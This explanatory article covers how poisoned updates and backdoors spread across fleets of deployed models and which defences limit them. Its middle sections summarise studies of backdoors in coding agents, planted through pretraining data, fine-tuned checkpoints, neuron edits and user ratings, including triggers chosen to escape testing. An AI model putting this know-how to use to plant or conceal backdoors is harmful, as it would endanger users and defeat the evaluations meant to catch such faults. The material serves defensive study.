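# Limiting the spread of poisoned updates across deployed machine-learning models

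## How one poisoned update reaches many copies

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, called its weights. A training program sets the weights by running the model on example data, measuring how far the outputs are from the desired ones, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this many thousands of times. Pretraining is the long first run, which for a language model usually uses text from the public web. Fine-tuning continues training from those weights on a smaller, more specific dataset, for instance to turn a general language model into one that writes software.

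Training a model costs a great deal and running it costs comparatively little, so a developer usually trains a model once and runs it many times. Each running or stored instance is a copy, and all the copies that receive the same updates form a fleet. An update is any change that someone sends to copies: new weights, a file of differences from the old weights, an adapter (a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones), or a file that changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. One example of the last kind is a chat template, which sets the layout of a conversation before the model processes it. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), open model hubs tend to treat templates and configuration files as editable interface code that the publisher's signature doesn't cover, although changing these files can change what the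 model does.

Because the copies are identical, any improvement from one training run reaches all of them, and so does any fault, including one that somebody introduced on purpose.

### From data to a running copy

Suppose a manufacturer has 100,000 cars on the road, each with a camera and a copy of the same traffic-sign classifier, a model that identifies the type of sign in a picture. The manufacturer wants the classifier to cope better with snow. Engineers collect photographs of snowy signs from their own test cars, contractors and public datasets, and label each one with the correct sign. They fine-tune the current weights on these photographs, then use photographs kept out of training to measure clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on ordinary inputs. If the accuracy is high enough, someone approves the new weights file and puts it on a download server. Each car fetches the file, stores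 it and loads it into memory, after which all 100,000 cars read signs with the same new weights.

*Sentry* (2025) describes this path in general terms, from dataset collection through training and evaluation to deployment. Language models tend to pass between more parties along the way. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) distinguishes the organisations that create a base model from those that fine-tune it for particular tasks, and mentions production models with dozens of contributing parties. Many of these handovers happen through public registries. The best known, Hugging Face, holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

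### Poisoning and backdoors

A poisoned update carries harmful behaviour or code that someone deliberately added through the data, the training process or later tampering. The crudest kind would make a classifier bad at everything, and engineers would notice as soon as they measured its accuracy on clean inputs. A backdoor avoids this because it is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature the attacker chose in advance.

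*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the standard example, describes a street-sign classifier that identified stop signs as speed limits when a special sticker was on the sign. To do the same to the fleet of cars, an attacker could add photographs of stickered stop signs, labeled "speed limit", to the training set. Training fits the weights to these photographs along with all the others. The model still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, so clean accuracy barely changes and the update passes evaluation. The attacker can then trigger the error by putting stickers on stop signs. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the intended result, here the share of encounters with a stickered stop sign in which the car reads a speed limit.

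Clean accuracy also matters to defenders because many defences lower it a little. A defence's accuracy drop is the number of percentage points by which it lowers clean accuracy.

Model files can also contain ordinary malicious code, which the usual malware scanners can help detect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from poisoning, in which a backdoor is stored in the model's weights and in effect instructs the model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears. Scanners that search for malicious code can't detect such a backdoor because it isn't code.

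### Where attackers enter

Five attackers matter for what follows. They differ in where along the path they have access.

| Attacker | Point of entry | In the traffic-sign fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | Data collection | Uploads mislabelled photographs to a dataset that the manufacturer uses |
| Update contributor | Shared training | Controls some of the cars that help to train the model, and sends in harmful weight changes |
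| Compromised producer | Training, evaluation or release | Takes over an engineer's account and issues a backdoored update with the manufacturer's valid signature |
| Channel attacker | Between release and installation | Swaps the file on the download server or on its way to the cars |
| Local tamperer | A copy already in place | Edits the weights stored in one car |

Participants contribute updates only when training is shared. Each participant keeps their data private, computes weight changes on their own machine and sends only those changes to a central server, which combines them. A participant who cheats can submit any numbers at all, and so does not need to influence the weights indirectly through misleading photographs.

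Data contributors have the weakest position and the lowest barrier to entry. They need no access to the producer, only a way to get material into a dataset that the producer will collect. But they cannot tell whether that material will survive filtering or influence the model as they hope. Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the policy institute IAPS, calls this approach "spray and pray".

A channel attacker can replace a model with something malicious. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list this among the risks of the open-model ecosystem and note that attackers have already exploited some of these risks. A recent example comes from the software around models. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reported in November that two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package on PyPI, the public index of Python software,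 contained a program that stole login credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and GitHub's build service as soon as Python started. The harmful part was code rather than weights, but it spread by the same route, from one publication to every installation that fetched those versions.

How many copies a local tamperer can reach depends on how the fleet stores its weights. In the car fleet, the tamperer reaches only one car. In a data centre, thousands of running copies may load from one stored file, so an edit to that file reaches them all. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes Lazarus, a technique published in November 2026 that turns a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units of a network. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains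 that the edit needs no retraining because the researchers repurposed neurons that rarely activate to detect a trigger and make the model output the attacker's command. The technique requires write access to the stored weights, which a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide. Microsoft has not seen anyone use it in a real attack.

Banerjee argues that defenders should protect training data first because direct edits to weights are fairly easy to detect. Setting weights to zero is obvious, and adding noise makes the model's measured error jump. This argument seems right for attackers who want to degrade a model, but it is less convincing for those who want a backdoor, because a model with a Lazarus edit behaves normally in standard evaluations and its measured error need not jump. The researchers Pogorelec quotes say that comparing the weights with the originals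 reliably reveals the edit, but this requires that someone has kept the originals and can vouch for them.

### The current case: coding agents

A car that misreads a stop sign acts on the error, and a coding agent can also act on a wrong output on an ordinary computer. A coding agent is a language model inside a program, called the harness, which shows it files and runs its commands, often with all the user's permissions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists model checkpoints (saved sets of weights), software packages, prompt templates and training datasets among the ways attackers can get into such a system.

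In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft post of 12 November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues discuss how two of these, poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, can each lead to remote code execution, where an attacker's program runs on the user's machine. Two research papers from the same autumn give measurements, one for each route.

A data contributor can plant a backdoor through the dataset. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, of which 0.1% was poison, and then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The backdoor survived this clean post-training. With the more effective type of poisoned document, attack success on the largest model, which had 4 billion weights, was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. It was lower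 on the smaller models, at 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. The poison had little visible effect in ordinary use. After pretraining, all the poisoned 4-billion models together averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model, and the agents almost never produced the malicious command without the trigger.

The 92.7% is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 runs produced the malicious command. If every prompt were equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8% per run would produce that figure. Hu and colleagues counted this way because a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. The figure also depends heavily on the trigger, which in this case was a file path containing a certain company name, something that can occur naturally on the victim's machine.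 With an artificial string of rare characters, which the attacker has to plant somewhere the agent will read it, the same measure was 10.5%.

In the checkpoint route, the attacker controls the fine-tuning and publishes the result as an apparently useful model. The producer is hostile from the start and can truthfully sign the file as its maker. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), three of whom are also named as authors on the Microsoft post, tested this in *Kerkoporta* on two open-weight models with 4 and 9 billion weights. When triggered, the agent would wipe the user's working directory, install a hook that leaks every command the user types, or open a connection for the attacker. They fine-tuned the models on about 2,400 clean task recordings plus a varying number of poisoned ones, then tested the agents on five public code repositories that were not used in training.

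| Poisoned recordings, relative to clean ones | Attack success on unfamiliar repositories |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0% |
| 25% | 32.7–63.4% |
| 50% | 84.1–94.8% |

The highest figure, 96.2%, came from the smaller model after a further short round of training to repair its coding ability. So this attack took a lot of poison, far more than an outsider could expect to slip into somebody else's fine-tuning set. For an attacker who owns the whole set that is no obstacle. (The 0.1% of Hu and colleagues is a share of pretraining text, and Syros and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates.)

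The fine-tuning damaged ordinary performance, and the repair worked unevenly. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, the smaller model fell from 31.0% to 24.1% and then rose to 35.6%, above its score before the attack. The larger model fell from 40.9% to 35.8% and recovered only to 36.5%. On a benchmark of real software bugs, it stayed about seven points below its clean score, though the gap mostly closes when runs that hit the time limit are excluded. A user who carefully compared the poisoned model with the clean one might notice a difference, but few people who download a model have a clean copy for comparison.

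Syros and colleagues planted the backdoor using recordings from one harness, Claude Code, but it also worked in two others, in 74–77% of trials under Pi and 37–63% under Codex. They could also tie the backdoor to a single harness, and then it never worked in a different one. An attacker can therefore target users across harnesses or only a chosen group, and in the second case anyone who tests the model in a different harness will not find the backdoor.

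### Three meanings of "spread"

The word "spread" covers three processes in this field, and a defence against one may do nothing about the others.

The simplest way for a poisoned update to spread is through the producer's own release system, which copies it to every car. Once the update is in that system, the attacker does not have to do anything more.

An attack can also replicate, meaning that one input works on many copies. A sticker that fools one car fools the next, because identical weights give the same answer to the same picture. Replication does not require a poisoned update, because identical models also share natural weaknesses. Someone who buys one car can search at leisure for a picture that its classifier misreads. The replication rate is the share of attacks successful on one copy that also work on another.

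The backdoor may also spread to a second company's model if that company fine-tunes the classifier for foreign road signs. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored sign detector for another task, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. Withdrawing the update from the 100,000 cars would not protect the second company's customers.

### Estimating the harm

A rough count of the damage from a distributed backdoor is a product of five factors:

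harmful events = *N* × *r* × *p* × *a* × *d*

Here *N* is the number of copies in the fleet, *r* is the share of copies that received the update, *p* is the chance that an attempted attack on a copy works, *a* is the number of attempts per copy per day, and *d* is the number of days until the producer withdraws the update.

As an invented but not absurd example, suppose all 100,000 cars receive the update (*r* = 1), the sticker works nine times in ten (*p* = 0.9), each car passes a stickered stop sign once in 50 days on average (*a* = 0.02), and the manufacturer needs two weeks to notice and react (*d* = 14). The cars would misread stop signs 25,200 times. If the manufacturer had first sent the update to 1% of the cars and waited, they would have misread stop signs 252 times in the same two weeks. If it had also reacted in two days, the number would have been 36.

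Some cars pass several stickers, so the number of events can exceed the number of affected cars. If the encounters are random, the expected number of cars with at least one misreading is *N* × *r* × (1 − e^(−*pad*)), about 22,300 in the example. For a coding agent, the number of affected copies may matter more than the number of events, since a thief needs a user's credentials only once. A modest success rate per try, *p*, offers little protection, because the term in parentheses approaches 1 over enough attempts.

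The factor *a* depends partly on the attacker and partly on the trigger. Stickers take effort to place, while a file path that turns up in the victim's own work supplies attempts without any effort from the attacker. This is why Hu and colleagues consider their natural trigger the more dangerous of the two. Banerjee suggests that agents with the same base model might also pass a trigger phrase to one another in ordinary messages, each activating the next. If that happened, *a* would grow without further action by the attacker, but he offers this as a quick thought, not a finding.

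A backdoor that fires often is also easier to detect, so a high *a* tends to shorten *d*. Banerjee raises this objection to his own opening scenario, in which a poisoned coding agent plants bugs in American software for nine months before anyone finds out. A trigger that broad would quite plausibly be discovered before release, while an obscure phrase would stay hidden but reach few victims. The harness-specific backdoor of Syros and colleagues weakens this trade-off somewhat, because a trigger can be common among the intended victims and absent from the testing environment.

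The formula is a crude model. It treats the factors as constants, but in a gradual release *r* changes from day to day, so one has to calculate each day separately and add the results. It covers only the period before the update is withdrawn, although stolen credentials remain compromised afterwards. It also gives an average, which hides how closely identical copies succeed or fail together. It is still good enough to show where each family of defences acts.

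Limiting what any one contributor can change lowers *p* by weakening a backdoor before it gets into the weights. Tests before acceptance act on *r*, because they determine whether an update reaches every copy or none. Checksums are short values computed from a file to reveal changes, and signatures let anyone check who approved an exact file. Both also act on *r*, since each car can use them to reject a file that the manufacturer never approved. Training records mainly shorten *d*, by letting an operator look up which updates a poisoned dataset went into. Giving each copy slightly different random weights is meant to lower *p* on at least some copies. Staged release keeps *r* small during the first days, and rollback ends *d*.

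None of these changes *N* unless the fleet is split between separately trained models, and none changes *a*. They also don't limit how much harm a single event does. For coding agents, measures outside the model serve that purpose. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft's guidance includes minimal permissions, isolated environments for running the agent's code, and human approval for high-impact commands.

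Different defences also provide evidence that an update is unaltered, that a particular party made it, that it is harmless, or that an attack hidden in it will not work on every copy. People can easily mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence of another. If an intruder in the manufacturer's release system signs the backdoored classifier with the manufacturer's key, all 100,000 cars can verify that the file is unaltered and carries the manufacturer's approval, but they will still read stickered stop signs as speed limits.

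## Limiting what any one contributor can change

A manufacturer that trains on other people's photographs can try to spot the bad ones, and it can also train the model so that a few bad ones have little effect. A training method has bounded influence if it guarantees that a contributor with a given budget cannot change the result beyond a stated amount. Both the budget and the change need a unit. The budget may be counted in photographs or participants, and the change may be measured in the model's answer to one picture or in its weights. A bound in one unit doesn't automatically give a bound in another, because a tiny change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour. For example, the Lazarus edits described earlier altered fewer than ten neurons.

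Ordinary training has no such guarantee.

### How little poison is enough

Capping each contributor at a small share of the data is a poor safeguard, because an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned documents however large the dataset is. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set also included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

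Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A developer who limited every contributor to 0.01% of a 260-billion-token dataset would still accept up to 26 million tokens from each, about 60 times what this attack needed.

The figure of 250 poisoned documents does not apply to every backdoor, because gibberish is easy to teach. Hu and colleagues wanted an agent to issue a specific command even after a full course of clean post-training, and they used about 100 million poisoned tokens, though they were not looking for the minimum. Souly and colleagues also found that further clean training slowly weakened a different backdoor that switched the model from English to German. They found more generally that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the proportion of the training data that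 was poisoned. This also held in fine-tuning, where they taught Meta's Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

Chatbot users can contribute training data just by rating answers, because developers sometimes train on the ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who chooses the prompts and the ratings but cannot write the model's answers. To get false answers, the attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true statement on heads and a false one on tails, then votes for the false statement whenever it comes up.

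The researchers simulated this on open models with 7 billion weights, not on a live service. With 200 malicious ratings among 2,000, the model's choice of a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to 51% in multiple-choice questions, and to 65% if the attacker's prompts also included the question. The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With the same 200 malicious ratings, it reverted to its original answers about the animal, and even 5,000 among 10,000 produced the false claim only 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant. After 200 malicious ratings, 60% of the model's open-ended solutions switched off a standard security check. The attack on the invented animal was much less effective under DPO, another common training method.

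Dilution also helped little here. In multiple-choice tests on fake financial news, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones produced a 73% success rate, compared with 34% with no poison. Limiting the ratings counted per account would be an easy way to bound each user's influence. If a service counted only ten ratings from each user, an attacker who wanted 200 would need 20 accounts, which is an obstacle only where accounts are hard to create.

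### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a training method with a bound that anyone can check by counting votes. For the traffic-sign classifier, it would work as follows.

1. Split the data. A hash function turns each labelled photograph into a number, and this number determines which of *k* partitions the photograph joins. The assignment depends on that photograph alone, so adding others cannot move it.
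2. Train *k* models, each on one partition only.
3. Show every new picture to all *k* models and return the label with the most votes.

A poisoned photograph lands in one partition, so it can influence only one model and change only one vote. The same goes for removing a photograph. At worst, the affected model switches from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has *a* votes and the runner-up *b*, then after *r* insertions or removals the winner still has at least *a* − *r* votes and the runner-up at most *b* + *r*. The winner therefore stays ahead as long as

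2*r* < *a* − *b*

Suppose 36 of 50 models classify a picture as a stop sign, 10 classify it as a speed limit, and the remaining four assign other labels. Twelve poisoned photographs can narrow the vote to 24–22 at worst, so the answer is still "stop". A thirteenth can force a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favor of whichever label comes first in a fixed order, so the thirteenth photograph can change the answer only if "speed limit" precedes "stop". A fourteenth can change it regardless. Altering an existing photograph counts as one removal plus one insertion, so the same bound covers only half as many alterations.

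The argument works for any fixed picture, including one of a stop sign with a sticker on it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the method covers backdoors, provided the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data. The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, whether or not it was correct. Its strength also varies from picture to picture. Where the models split 27–23, it holds for only one poisoned photograph.

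The models have to be independent. Levine and Feizi sort each partition and fix the random seeds so that the same photographs always produce the same model. They also calculate the constants for rescaling pixel values separately in each partition, because a single photograph could affect every model if the constants came from the whole dataset. By the same reasoning, if all 50 models start from the same pretrained weights, the guarantee does not cover poison in the pretraining data.

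Accuracy falls because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. The last column shows how many insertions or removals the method provably withstands while still classifying at least half of the test pictures correctly.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy | Insertions or removals withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
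| | | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| | | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| | | 1,000 | 44.52% | none |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| | | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

Going from 50 models to 100 lowered accuracy on the traffic signs by 33 points and also weakened the guarantee. With 43 kinds of sign, each of the 100 models trained on an average of about nine examples of each kind, and the typical model was right only 35.6% of the time. The guarantee can reach at most *k*/2 with *k* models, so adding models raises the maximum, but poorly trained models seldom agree enough to get near it. Digits are so easy to learn that 50 images per model are enough.

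A manufacturer that trusts its photographs but not their labels can do much better. In a variant for this case, every model learns from all the pictures but only from the labels in its own partition. With 50 models, the variant reached 97.09% accuracy on the traffic signs and withstood 25 wrong labels; with 400 models, it reached 95.80% and withstood 176. This suggests that the full method loses at least eight points of accuracy on this task at 50 models. But the variant would not stop the sticker attack, in which the attacker supplies the pictures too.

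The method looks impractical for large language models. With *k* models it can withstand at most *k*/2 poisoned documents, so withstanding 250 would take at least 500 models, each pretrained on about 0.2% of the text, and all of them would have to run for every query. What the models would vote on is also unclear, since two good answers to the same question rarely match word for word.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later refined the splitting by using each example in several models, in a fixed pattern, which gives stronger guarantees. Further refinements may gain little. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both the original splitting and this refinement come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness if the conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible.

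Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, question the even spread of examples that hashing produces. They score each example for signs of poisoning and use the scores to decide which model trains on it. Poison confined to three models can affect only three votes, however much of it there is. In their experiments, which covered wrong labels in tabular data with two classes, this method was more robust than existing ensembles, provided the training set was sound enough. However, each example's score depends on the whole training set, so adding one example could send others to different models. The argument that one example can change only one vote then fails, and the evidence for this variant is experimental.

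All these guarantees depend on the number of poisoned examples, and a contractor who supplies 1,000 photographs could poison all 1,000. The manufacturer could send everything from one contractor to the same partition. The argument above would then apply to the number of malicious contractors rather than the number of poisoned examples, as long as one contractor could not pose as several.

### Combining updates from many participants

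Shared training, in which the cars send in weight changes instead of photographs, is known as federated learning. In each round the server sends out the current weights *w*, participant *i* sends back a proposed change Δᵢ, and the server adds the average of the *n* proposals:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + (1/*n*) Σ Δᵢ

Averaging updates lets any one participant move the weights by any amount. With *n* participants, an attacker who wants to move the weights by *d* submits *n* × *d*, which becomes *d* after the division by *n*.

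The median, the trimmed mean and Krum are three well-known alternatives to averaging that are harder for one contributor to skew. Suppose five cars propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 50 to one weight. The average is 10.16, but the median, or middle value, is 0.2. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.23. The server calculates the median or trimmed mean separately for each weight. Krum instead compares whole updates and keeps only the one closest to its nearest neighbours.

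These rules handle an absurd value like 50 well, but an attacker who knows the rule will submit something plausible. The rules can also discard a lot of information from honest contributors. A car driven in the mountains produces different updates from one driven in a city, and Krum keeps only one car's update.

### Clipping and noise

Clipping puts a hard limit on each participant without judging who is honest. The server measures the length of each update, written ‖Δᵢ‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and shrinks any update longer than a chosen limit *C*:

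clip(Δᵢ) = Δᵢ × min(1, *C*/‖Δᵢ‖)

The direction stays the same and the length is now at most *C*. If *m* of the *n* participants are attackers, their joint contribution to the average is (1/*n*) times a sum of *m* updates, none longer than *C*. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so the attackers can shift the average by at most

*mC*/*n*

per round, compared with sending nothing. (Compared with *m* honest participants in their place the limit is 2*mC*/*n*, because the honest updates might have pointed the other way.)

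With 10 attackers among 1,000 cars and *C* = 1, the shift is at most 0.01 per round. But attackers can push in the same direction every round, so after 500 rounds the shifts can add up to 5, five times the longest update any participant may submit. Honest participants' updates may do little to reverse this, because the backdoor concerns stickered signs that do not appear in their data.

For this reason, servers often add random noise as well:

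*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + (1/*n*) Σ clip(Δᵢ) + noise, with noise drawn from *N*(0, σ²) for each weight

Here *N*(0, σ²) is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise obscures what remains after clipping. A larger σ makes it harder to tell a model trained with the attackers from one trained without them, but it also obscures more of the honest contribution. Later rounds of training can repair some of this damage, which isn't possible when noise is added to a finished model.

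### CRFL's certificate

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses clipping and noise to provide a guarantee about individual predictions. The server clips the combined model instead of each update. In every round, it averages the updates, shrinks the averaged weights if their overall length exceeds a limit, and adds noise. After the last round, it generates 1,000 noisy versions of the final weights, uses all of them to classify each input, and returns the most common label. Unlike the models in Deep Partition Aggregation, these versions all come from a single training run.

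The proof compares the actual training run with an imaginary one in which the attackers behaved honestly. Because of the noise, each run produces a probability distribution over possible weights, not a single set. Xie and colleagues show that the distance between the two distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most

*K*‖δ‖²/σ²

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the trigger, meaning how much it alters an input, and σ is the noise in the attacked round. The factor *K* grows with the number of attackers, the poisoned share of their data and the amount by which they scale up their updates. It shrinks with every clean round after the attack, because more clipping and fresh noise make the two runs more alike.

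The vote supplies the other half of the argument. If the leading label gets a share *p*₁ of the votes and the runner-up *p*₂, the two runs must return the same label as long as the distance between them is no more than −ln(1 − (√*p*₁ − √*p*₂)²). For a vote of 70% to 10%, this comes to about 0.32. Combining the two halves gives the largest trigger that the certificate covers:

‖δ‖ < σ × √(−ln(1 − (√*p*₁ − √*p*₂)²) / *K*)

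Doubling the noise would double the certified trigger size if the votes stayed the same, but noisier models agree less and make more mistakes.

The certificate depends on strong assumptions. The proof requires a convex training problem, roughly one whose error surface has a single valley, which excludes neural networks. It also assumes that the attackers all act in the same round and behave honestly in every other round. To calculate *K*, the server has to assume how many attackers there are and how strongly they scale their updates. Xie and colleagues tested CRFL on logistic regression, a simple model that meets the convexity condition, using loan records and handwritten characters. They measured the share of inputs that were both correctly classified and certified, not the attack success rate. Adding more noise let them certify the model against larger triggers but lowered its accuracy.

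Others have since measured CRFL's effect on accuracy. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports that CRFL could stop F3BA, a stronger attack, only with so much noise that accuracy fell sharply. In one ten-participant comparison in *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), CRFL reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 73.9% for RFA, a rule that gives outlying updates less weight.

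### Filtering first, then adding less noise

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, tried to get by with less noise. In each round their server compares the directions of all the updates, keeps the largest group of similar ones, which must include more than half of the participants, and drops the rest. It then clips the remaining updates to *S*, the median length of all the updates in that round. Attackers in the minority cannot push this median beyond the range of honest values. Finally the server adds noise in proportion to *S*:

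σ = (*S*/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

The constants ε and δ (not the trigger δ above) come from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a published result. Smaller values mean less influence and more noise. The supporting proof covers linear models, and the evidence for neural networks comes from experiments.

One of these experiments shows why filtering matters. On a network-traffic dataset with 40 attackers among 100 participants, noise alone removed the backdoor completely only at σ = 0.10, where accuracy fell to 54.2%. After filtering and clipping, noise at σ = 0.01 was enough to remove the backdoor, and accuracy was 100%.

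The researchers also compared several rules on CIFAR-10, against attackers who kept their updates close to honest ones to avoid detection.

| Rule | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | 92.2% | – |
| Averaging | 89.8% | 81.9% |
| Krum | 56.7% | 100% |
| Median | 50.1% | 0% |
| Clipping and noise without filtering | 78.9% | 0% |
| FLAME | 91.9% | 0% |

Krum did worse than no defence. Nguyen and colleagues explain that discarding many honest updates while missing the poisoned ones increases the attackers' share of the remaining updates.

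FLAME sometimes lowers accuracy by more than the 0.3 points seen in this test. The FLAME paper reports that accuracy fell by less than 0.4% in all experiments, but its results include two larger drops. Against an attack that uses rare, unusual images, FLAME cut the attack's success rate from 42.8% to 4.0%, while accuracy fell from 84.3% to 79.3%. Against another attack, it cut the success rate from 56.1% to 0.5%, while accuracy fell from 68.8% to 65.1%.

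A more recent test shows more clearly how much the simple rules degrade the model when nobody attacks. In *PoCQ*, Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) trained a classifier for images of colon tissue across 20 simulated hospitals. Their own method has no central server. A few other participants check each update by comparing its size and direction with the median of the updates they hold, and publish the numbers behind their votes so that others can recheck them. In the sign-flipping attack, four of the 20 participants reversed the sign of every number in their updates.

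| Rule | Similar data, no attack | Uneven data, no attack | Uneven data, sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 78.8% | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| Krum | 69.5% | 45.5% | 42.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 78.9% | 76.9% | 67.7% |
| Median | 78.5% | 76.2% | 68.2% |
| PoCQ | 78.8% | 77.6% | 77.2% |

When each hospital had a different mix of tissue types, Krum lowered performance by 32 points without any attack. The median lowered it by 1.4 points and the trimmed mean by 0.7, but neither gave meaningful protection against sign flipping.

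These figures are accuracies on ordinary images, so they don't show how well PoCQ would stop a backdoor, and there is reason to doubt that it would. With uneven data, its checks excluded 91% of sign-flipped updates and 93% of those with added noise, but none from an attack called LIE ("a little is enough"), which keeps its changes within the normal range. The LIE updates were closer to the consensus direction than honest ones were, with an average similarity of 0.69 against 0.23. They did little harm to accuracy with only four attackers, but a backdoor can work without harming accuracy. Clipping's limit of *mC*/*n* would still hold against such an attack, because it doesn't depend on identifying the attackers.

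### When attackers are half of the participants

If half of the participants train honestly and the other half train, just as competently, towards a model with a backdoor, a rule that uses only the updates cannot identify the honest half, because its input is the same whichever half is honest. When Nguyen and colleagues raised the attackers' share from 25% to 60%, FLAME worked below one half and failed above it, as expected, because the largest group of similar updates then belonged to the attackers.

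Abed and colleagues found that coordination among attackers matters as well as their number. Against sign flipping, PoCQ still reached 77.6% accuracy with eight attackers among 20 contributors. With ten attackers, half the total, accuracy fell to 13.2% and PoCQ rejected 96% of honest updates. Against random noise, accuracy was still 73.1% with 11 attackers, a majority. Flipped updates point roughly the same way, so they can form a rival consensus, while noisy updates differ too much from one another to do so.

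Small groups of checkers add a risk, since attackers can be a majority in a sample even when they are a minority overall. If eight of the 20 updates came from attackers and a checker held five drawn at random, most of those five would be flipped about 30% of the time. PoCQ withstood this because several checkers vote on each update, and votes from checkers with a poor record count for less.

A server needs information from outside the updates to get past the limit of one half. Abed and colleagues describe FLTrust, in which the server trains a reference model on its own small, clean dataset and gives more weight to updates that agree with it. A server can also make participants harder to fake. For example, a carmaker can tie each participant to a physical vehicle, so that an attacker must control half of the participating cars to send half of the updates. In an open project with anonymous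 sign-up, the same attacker may need only a script that registers accounts.

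## Checksums: whether a copy matches the approved model

Once the manufacturer has approved a set of weights, it has to make sure that all 100,000 cars run those weights and no others. The manufacturer computes a checksum from the approved file, and each car computes one from its own file by the same method and compares the two. If the checksums differ, the files are different, and if they match, the files are identical byte for byte, provided the method is strong enough.

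If the approved file contains a backdoor, an exact copy of it will still match. Saving the same weights in a different number format changes the bytes, so a mismatch doesn't prove sabotage.

### Two changes that cancel

The simplest checksum is the sum of the numbers in a file. Suppose a file holds four weights, 5, −12, 20 and 3, which add up to 16. A transmission error that turned the 20 into 21 would raise the sum to 17, and the car would reject the file. But if an attacker changes the 5 to −123 and the −12 to 116, the first weight falls by 128 and the second rises by 128, so the sum is still 16. Random errors rarely cancel out like this, but an attacker can always change one weight to offset a change in another.

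SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function, scrambles the whole input through many rounds of bit operations and returns 256 bits, however long the input is. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half of the output bits in a pattern that looks random, so an attacker who alters the file has no obvious second change that would restore the approved hash. The attacker can only use trial and error, and each altered file has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of matching.

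Many files share each hash, because there are more possible files than hashes. The check relies on it being infeasible to find a second file with the same hash as the approved model. A compromised producer has an easier task because they can write both files, a harmless one for approval and a harmful one for release. Any matching pair would do, which cuts the search to about 2¹²⁸ attempts, still far too many to be feasible.

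If a car fetches the file and its reference hash from the same server, an attacker who controls the server can replace both, so someone has to sign the hash. A single reference hash also works only if all copies are supposed to be identical, which rules out giving each car slightly different weights.

### Covering every file

A large model is usually a folder containing several weight files, a configuration file, a tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens) and often a chat template. A manifest lists the hash of each file. NVIDIA uses a format of this kind, OpenSSF Model Signing, for the models it publishes. One signature covers the whole manifest, so a user can verify the weights, configuration and tokenizer together, and signing the files doesn't change them. A careful checker also rejects any file that isn't in the manifest, since the program that loads the model might read it.

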